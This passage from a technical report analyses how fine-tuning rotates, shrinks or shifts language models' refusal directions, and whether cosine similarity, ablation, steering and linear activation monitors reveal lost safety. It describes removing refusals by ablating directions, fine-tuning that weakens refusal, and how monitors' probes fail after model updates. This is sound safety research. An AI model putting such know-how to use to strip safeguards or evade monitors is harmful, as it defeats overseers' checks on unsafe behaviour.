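The ablation results raise a problem with premise 1. The refusal direction controls refusal in the original model, but the direction extracted after fine-tuning may not.

After Llama had learned the supplied answers, it refused essentially all of 60 new harmful prompts, and ablating its own refusal direction removed only 6% of the refusals, compared with 71% after distillation. The difference appeared after the first task and persisted across three random seeds. The direction still separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so a researcher extracting it would not have noticed the change. The difference was smaller in Mistral, where ablation removed 19% of refusals after training on supplied answers and 32% after distillation. In a single run with Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 15% and 59%.

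This could mean that refusal now depends on several directions, on a different one, or on another layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one direction at one layer, so their results don't show which. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* suggests that training on refusals with varied opening words can make refusal harder to remove by ablating a single direction. That could be one cause, but it can't fully explain the Llama result, because the combined method used the same refusals and ablation still removed 54%.

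The same paper reports a similar mismatch in the released OLMo checkpoints. The direction after supervised fine-tuning was closely aligned with the final model's at every layer, but ablating it reduced refusal substantially less than ablating the directions of later checkpoints. A high or fairly high cosine (0.827 in the Llama case) therefore does not establish that two directions have the same effect on refusal.

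The ratio is unreliable when a model rarely refuses. Mistral trained on the tasks alone refused only 15% of the 60 prompts, so a few extra refusals after ablation made its result negative.

### Public fine-tunes

Researchers trained the models above under controlled conditions, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't know how its maker trained it, and might hope to use the cosine as a quick safety check. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested this in *Safety Direction Adapter* on 20 public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They chose models with informative documentation and varied purposes, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe.

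They extracted each direction from a middle layer at the last token. The cosine similarity between each direction and the original model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. They then ran 15 public tests covering four areas: harmful requests, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusal, and general knowledge and reasoning. They scored each area from 0 to 100 and measured degradation mainly by the average number of points lost across the four.

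Han and Takahashi found only a weak association between cosine similarity and degradation. If a high cosine meant little degradation, the rank correlation would be strongly negative. A model can lose points on their average by becoming less capable or by refusing too much, so the last column uses only harmful requests and was calculated for this report from their published scores.

| | Correlation with average loss | Correlation with loss on harmful requests |
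|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | −0.45 | −0.83 |
| Both small families (12 models) | −0.23 | −0.49 |
| All four families (20 models) | Between −0.3 and 0.3 | −0.22 |

The correlation of −0.83 suggests that the cosine can be informative within one family, but three models account for much of the correlation. One is the pretrained base model, which Han and Takahashi included as a comparison. The other two are Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct. In the weights that Han and Takahashi examined, all three differ from the original chat model by 18.3%, while the remaining five differ by at most 3.8%.

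The most likely explanation is that Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were fine-tuned from the pretrained base model, not the safety-trained one. If so, their cosines of 0.18 and 0.41 don't measure how fine-tuning changed the original model's safety training, because these two models never had it. Among the other five models, the correlation is about −0.6, which is weak evidence from so few models.

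Individual models show why the average loss needs care. The table gives the points lost in each area, with negative numbers for improvements.

| Model | Cosine | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Unnecessary refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama 1B) | 0.18 | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| hh_harmful (Llama 8B) | 0.21 | −3.3 | 22.4 | 19.8 | 31.2 | 17.5 |
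| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen 1.7B) | 0.92 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| LeetCoder (Llama 8B) | 0.95 | 13.3 | 14.9 | −9.2 | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen 1.7B) | 0.97 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

Han and Takahashi cite Sushi-Coder and DynaGuard as models that degraded despite high cosine similarity. Of the two, only Sushi-Coder became less safe, since it answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning. DynaGuard lost points mainly through unnecessary refusals and lower general ability, and its score on harmful requests barely changed. LeetCoder is a better second example than DynaGuard.

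Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model for calling software tools, is the opposite case. Its refusal direction turned by about 45 degrees, yet it did 18.5 points better on harmful requests and 29.7 points worse on unnecessary refusals. Mistral behaved similarly after learning the supplied answers, but Qwen3-1.7B-FC was trained for another purpose. Neither change is apparent from its average loss of 0.9 points.

The cosine was sometimes uninformative because of where Han and Takahashi measured it. One Qwen3.5-27B model scored 1.00 at layer 28 because its maker had changed only layers 48 to 63. For several models, choosing another layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5. A threshold such as 0.9 therefore means little unless the layer and token positions are specified.

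The behaviour scores have weaknesses too. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Every tested model also had a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the refusal lost in fine-tuning. Such noise would weaken any correlation, so Han and Takahashi's results are evidence against using the cosine as a safety check, but they don't prove that it has no relation to refusal.

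### What the original direction restored

The purpose of Han and Takahashi's paper was to repair fine-tuned models. They extracted a direction from each original model and used it to edit the weights of its descendants:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top W$$

Here *W* is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and **v** is the original model's direction, scaled to length 1. The edit amplifies the component of the matrix's output along **v**. In the version they emphasise, each layer has its own direction, and λ is 0.2 for the small models, which amplifies that component by 20%.

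The eight Llama 1B models averaged 50.9 on harmful requests before the patch and 59.3 after it, compared with 55.8 for the original chat model. Their average for general ability stayed at 7.3, far below the original's 16.9, and unnecessary refusals increased slightly. The four Qwen 1.7B models had not lost any points on harmful requests on average, and the patch raised their score from 64.7 to 68.2.

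The Llama result depends on which judge scores the answers. The gain was 8.5 points by majority vote, but 12.1 points with one judge and slightly negative with each of the other two.

Across the 12 small models, the correlation between the cosine and the patch's average gain was −0.40, so if anything the patch helped more where the cosine was lower. If rotation stopped a model from responding to its old direction, the patch should have helped less there. Aegis-SFT-DPO, with a cosine of 0.18, gained 6.5 points on the four-area average, while Sushi-Coder, with a cosine of 0.97, gained 0.1. Code-instruct, with a cosine of 0.41, lost 2.0 points, so a low cosine did not guarantee a gain.

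*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* reports a similar repair in a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original refusal direction at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was found cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for adversarial strings, from 31% to 4%. So the original direction can still work even when a newly extracted one points elsewhere. In that situation, a low cosine is a better measure of how the average activations have changed than of whether the model can still refuse.

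### Within a run, across methods and across models

Whether the score tracks refusal depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares.

Within a single run of ordinary fine-tuning, cosine similarity and refusal probably move together. Du and colleagues saw the refusal direction drift fastest early in training, when earlier work had found the greatest loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 everyday instructions, its weights drifted along a direction associated with harmful behaviour, and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

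A correlation between the score and refusal over the course of training is weak evidence that the score tracks refusal, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. A better test is whether the score also reverses when refusal does. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, Mistral's attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 65.4% after training on science questions and 72.9% after summarisation, then fell to 57.9% after code. For the score to track this, the refusal direction would have to turn partway back toward the original during the code training.

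Whether the score tracks refusal across training methods depends on what the methods do. ProCon's versions all apply the same kind of restraint, and those with less drift tended to keep more refusals. SafeHold, which also restrains the model during harmful fine-tuning, reduced both the rotation of the refusal direction and the loss of refusals. But the score no longer tracks refusal when some of the methods teach the model to refuse more, as the supplied answers did.

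A comparison across unrelated public models mixes these different relations between the cosine and refusal. Some makers weaken refusal by accident when they train on code or mathematics, some remove it on purpose, and others strengthen it. The models also come from different families, and the cosines are measured at different layers. We should therefore expect a weak overall correlation, even if the cosine tracks refusal closely within many individual runs.

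The findings are compatible because the effect of a rotation on refusal depends on where the direction turned and on what else changed. Larger rotations may reliably accompany greater losses of refusal in models fine-tuned only on ordinary tasks, but that relation cannot be assumed to hold for a model with an unknown training history.

Rotation of the refusal direction is neither sufficient nor necessary for a loss of refusal. Mistral's direction rotated with the supplied answers, yet the model kept refusing. Lee and colleagues removed Llama's refusals by training only the layers above the measured one, which left the direction at that layer unchanged. Rotation may still contribute to the loss of refusal in ordinary task training, and Du and colleagues claim only that drift is one of the causes.

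Two modified versions of ProCon could test whether rotation of the refusal direction is an important cause of the decline in refusal. The first would hold the projections of harmful and harmless prompts fixed while encouraging the direction to rotate, and the second would hold the direction fixed while letting the projections change. If rotation is an important cause, refusal should decline under the first version, even though harmful prompts project as far along the old direction as before.

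## Tests of whether the direction still controls refusal

A researcher who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can learn much of what a rotation of the refusal direction means by measuring activations and intervening on them. This takes less compute than retraining the model with modified penalties.

### Length and position together

The length ratio, ‖**r**ₜ‖/‖**r**₀‖, times the cosine gives the new gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the old direction as a share of the old gap. To find the position of the two groups, the researcher projects the new activations onto the old direction. Let $m_0$ be the midpoint between the two class averages in the original model and $m_t$ the midpoint after fine-tuning, both measured along the old direction. The shift is

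$$s = \frac{m_t - m_0}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_0 \rVert}$$

The harmful average lies half a gap above the midpoint. Its new position relative to the old midpoint, in units of the old gap, is therefore

$$s + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_0 \rVert}\cos\theta$$

In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the cosine was 0.89 and the length ratio was 1. The midpoint fell from 4.5 to 2.33, a shift of −0.72, so the harmful average is now at −0.72 + 0.44 = −0.28. A model that refused only prompts above the old midpoint would answer the average harmful prompt.

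The midpoint only approximates the real threshold. A better estimate is the projection value that best separates the prompts the original model refused from those it answered. The researcher can then compare the share of harmful prompts that still project above this value after fine-tuning with the fine-tuned model's refusal rate. If 90% project above it but the model refuses only 10%, the cause probably lies in later layers or tokens, or the projection never determined refusal.

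### Overlap between subspaces

Refusal may depend on several directions at once, in which case a single cosine can mislead. *RefusalGuard* extracts *k* perpendicular directions from each checkpoint, stores them as the columns of matrices $B_0$ and $B_t$, and compares the subspaces they span:

$$\text{Drift}(B_0, B_t) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In this case, the singular values are the cosines of the principal angles, which are the angles between the two subspaces' directions when they are matched as closely as possible. Drift is therefore 1 minus the average of these cosines, which is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones. If each checkpoint has only one direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

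Suppose the model uses a plane to represent refusal, and the difference of means points along one axis of the plane before fine-tuning and along the other axis afterwards. The cosine between the two directions is 0, but the drift is 0 because the plane hasn't moved.

The result depends on *k*, the number of directions extracted. If refusal uses two directions and the researcher extracts five, the other three are mostly noise. If the researcher also uses separate prompts to extract the directions from each checkpoint, the measured drift would be about 0.6 even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. A split-half estimate of drift within one checkpoint would reveal this.

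The paper also projects new activations onto the old subspace and reports the length of the result, $\lVert B_0^\top \mathbf{h}_t(x) \rVert$. This length has no sign, so a prompt at −6 along a single direction looks the same as one at 6. Telling them apart requires the individual coordinates.

As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, the projected length fell while drift and attack success rate rose. After LoRA training, the model complied with 69% to 75% of requests in three test sets. Because these measures changed together within a single run, the trends don't show which change caused the model to refuse less often.

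### Removing and adding the direction

A researcher with both checkpoints can ablate or add either direction, old or new, in each model. A random direction of the same length is a useful control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers.

In a checkpoint that has stopped refusing, adding the direction is a more useful test than ablating it, especially if the researcher includes harmless prompts. In the threshold example, the model refuses when the projection is above 1. A common shift lowered the average projection from 6 to 0 for harmful prompts and from −4 to −10 for harmless ones, so adding 6 to every projection restores both averages. When the direction shortened instead, the harmful average fell to −1 while the harmless average stayed at −4. Adding 7 restores the harmful average to 6 but raises the harmless average to 3, so the model refuses harmless prompts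 too. Lee and colleagues observed this side effect in Qwen2.5-14B.

Quite different directions can all trigger refusal when added to a model's activations, so a refusal caused by adding a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, however, the wording of the refusals varied with the direction, so adding a direction can help show which kind of refusal it produces.

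Exchanging directions is most informative when the cosine is moderate or low. At a cosine of 0.99, ablating the old direction leaves the new difference of means with 14% of its length, so it is almost the same intervention as ablating the new direction. At 0.72, 69% of the length remains.

### Similar directions with different effects

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets compared five public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the pretrained base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and the final chat model. The base model rarely refused, and ablation had a negligible effect on it. All four later checkpoints refused nearly all of the 60 AdvBench prompts.

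Ablating the direction had a much smaller effect after supervised fine-tuning than at the later stages, even though the direction already closely matched the final one. Its length was also similar at most layers, so comparing lengths would not have revealed the difference either.

Because the directions are so similar, ablating the final model's direction in the earlier checkpoint should also have a small effect. The smaller effect in the earlier checkpoint is more likely due to a difference in how the two models produce refusals. The earlier model may have another route to refusal, or may refuse with less of the signal. Labunets did not test these explanations, and the stages differ in both data and training method, so the comparison can't show which part of the later training made refusal more dependent on the direction.

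### Exchanging directions between checkpoints

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) exchanged refusal directions between three versions of Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. (Hongzhe Du led this study; Yanrui Du led the work on ProCon.) The versions were the pretrained base model, Meta's Instruct model and Tulu 3 SFT. Another team trained Tulu 3 SFT from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, so it is not an earlier stage of Instruct.

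Each direction was computed from 128 AdvBench and 128 Alpaca prompts, at the layer and token position that a search found most effective. The table shows the share of 100 test prompts whose responses contained a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | No intervention | Pretrained base direction | Tulu direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts, direction ablated** | | | | |
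| Pretrained base | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Tulu SFT | 99% | 99% | 79% | – |
| Instruct | 98% | 95% | 36% | 1% |
| **Harmless prompts, direction added** | | | | |
| Pretrained base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Tulu SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The pretrained base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the two post-trained models. Ablating the base model's direction in those models removed almost no refusals. Hongzhe Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction changes during post-training and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to the resulting models. The cosine may be low partly because the search for each model's direction can choose a different layer or token position.

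Incompatible coordinates are an unlikely explanation for the refusal direction's poor transfer, because a direction separating true from false statements did transfer. That direction was very similar in all three versions of the model, and adding the pretrained base model's truthfulness direction changed the trained models' true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own.

Adding the pretrained base direction made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so "transfers poorly" doesn't describe every result in the table. Ablating the direction removed none of Tulu's refusals of harmful prompts. The direction could therefore cause refusal in Tulu without being necessary for it.

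Ablating the Tulu direction cut refusals from 98% to 36% in Instruct, but only from 99% to 79% in Tulu itself. As in OLMo, refusal after supervised fine-tuning was hard to remove with a single direction. The difficulty can't be due to the vector alone, since the same vector reduced refusals more in Instruct.

These comparisons are between a pretrained base model and models trained to refuse, so they don't show how well directions transfer after a safety-trained model learns a new task. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer by comparing a model before and after training against jailbreaks. The researchers add a direction associated with the defence to the undefended model to see whether refusals increase, and subtract it from the defended model to see whether they decrease. They also add the direction on benign prompts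 to check for unnecessary refusals, which varied between the two models tested. They read a sample of the answers because a classifier that looks only at opening words can mistake a cautious answer for compliance.

### Directions that outlast later training

A direction can still cause refusal after the model has learned to refuse without it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to have this redundancy. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, then trained the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed from its activations.

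Of the ten directions tested in the final Llama-3 8B, three each cut compliance with benign prompts to below 10% when added, and two more each cut it to below 80%. These directions came from different points in training, yet they could still cause refusal at the end. But ablating all ten together raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%.

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a version with only the newest direction removed in each round. Adding five of its directions individually also lowered benign compliance below 80%, and one of them lowered it below 10%. Ablating all ten raised this version's attack success rate to 97%. The two models thus gave fairly similar results under addition, but only the other model could still refuse without the directions.

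Coalson and Hong interpret the result as redundancy among the directions. Redundancy is consistent with the results of ablating the first few directions, but it can't explain why refusal survives the removal of all ten. The model must have some other way to refuse, which the last round of training explicitly rewarded. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, since the last five directions had cosine similarities near zero with the model's activations.

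Ordinary fine-tuning may also create new mechanisms for refusal. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied five chat models whose weights had been edited to suppress the refusal direction. The edit had reduced the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, in which only about 0.1% of examples were refusals, raised the rate to 61% but reversed less than 1% of the edit in each model.

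Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, in a pattern almost unrelated to the original one. The models might therefore have learned a new way to produce some of the old signal, although the more obvious explanation is that refusal returned through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues expect the old direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they did not test this. They could test it by projecting the new activations onto the old direction and ablating that direction again.

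### When the old readout no longer fits

An old direction can also fail in a new checkpoint because the signal has moved. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan studied this with monitors, which are linear probes for detecting safety-relevant information in a model's activations. Duan trained them on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models, then applied them unchanged after the models were quantized or fine-tuned. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

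The original probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 1.9% after quantization. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the activations, but the original probes no longer decoded it correctly.

Duan could often repair the old probe without labelled examples. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a targeted test of 216 monitors, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half the lost AUROC. The harmfulness monitors, however, returned to their original level. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made performance worse.

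A similar map could help test an old refusal direction that seems to have stopped working. If the direction works after the map realigns it, the refusal signal has moved rather than disappeared. But a map with a constant term can also cancel a common shift, so the researcher should measure the shift before applying the map. A flexible map can also create similarity where there was none, as Bosco and Srinivasan found with random directions.

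The "refusal-compliance" monitor was the most stable, with a large drop in 7.9% of cases across all updates, compared with 35.9% for harmfulness. Despite its name, it separates unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones that resemble them, not refused prompts from answered ones. Its stability is therefore evidence that information about harm survived, but weak evidence about refusal. AUROC also doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, so even a monitor with a stable AUROC may need a new threshold.

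### From measurements to a diagnosis

The table gives the diagnosis that each combination of results supports. "Lost" means the checkpoint refuses far fewer harmful prompts than the original model. A cosine counts as high if it is close to the split-half cosine.

| Refusal | Cosine | Length ratio | Shift | Interventions in the fine-tuned checkpoint | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | High | Near 1 | Near 0 | Ablating the old direction removes as many refusals as before | The direction still controls refusal |
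| Kept | Low | Any | Any | Ablating the new direction removes refusals; ablating the old one does not | Control has moved to the new direction |
| Kept | Any | Any | Any | Ablating either direction removes few refusals | Refusal has other routes |
| Lost | High | Near 1 | Negative | Adding the old direction restores refusals of harmful prompts without many new refusals of harmless ones | Common shift |
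| Lost | High | Well below 1 | Negative or near 0 | Adding the old direction restores refusals but also affects harmless prompts | Weaker signal |
| Lost | High | Near 1 | Near 0 | Adding the old direction works only in larger amounts, or not at all, though it worked in the original model | Change in later layers or tokens |
| Lost | High | Near 1 | Near 0 | Neither ablation nor addition had much effect in the original model either | The direction represented harm or topic |
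| Lost | Low | Any | Any | Adding the old direction restores refusals | The model still responds to the old signal, but harmful prompts no longer produce enough of it |

Real checkpoints will often fit more than one row, because fine-tuning can shorten, shift and rotate the direction at once. Restoring the original activations at the measured layer, as Lee and colleagues did, can confirm a diagnosis that points to later layers. The last row matches some of the models that Han and Takahashi patched. These models had a low cosine, but they still became safer when the patch strengthened the old direction.

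Ruellan and Benavides-Prado published enough about Llama-3-8B to try the table on a model that lost refusals through ordinary task training.

| Measurement | Original model | After three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the original direction | 1 | 0.891 |
| Length of the difference of means | 2.77 | 2.43 |
| Gap along the original direction | 2.77 | 2.17 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 97% | 64% |
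| Borderline benign prompts refused | 72% | 11% |
| Refusals removed by ablating the model's own direction | 69% | 65% |
| Split-half cosine | Not reported | Not reported |
| Average projections on the original direction | Not reported | Not reported |
| Effect of ablating or adding the other model's direction | Not reported | Not reported |

The new direction is 0.88 times as long as the original, and the gap between the class means along the original direction is 78% of its former size. With 112 prompts per class and the lowest class separation that Varshney measured in Qwen, a cosine similarity of 0.891 would correspond to a true rotation of roughly 16 to 28 degrees, so the direction has probably turned, though not far. Ablating the new direction removes nearly as large a share of refusals as ablation did before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model's refusals still depend on it.

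This estimate assumes that the model refuses above a fixed threshold and that each group of prompts follows a bell curve. The fall in the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 97% to 64% then means that the average harmful prompt moved about 1.5 standard deviations closer to the threshold. The fall from 72% to 11% for borderline benign prompts means that their average moved about 1.8 standard deviations, from above the threshold to below it. The model apparently became less ready to refuse either group without becoming worse at telling them apart.

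A common shift in the projections, a uniform shrinking of them, or a higher threshold in later layers would each have this effect. The smaller gap suggests some shrinking, but the published figures can't show whether it was enough to produce the effect. Regressing the new projections on the old ones would help to separate the three explanations, because a change in later layers alone would leave every projection unchanged.
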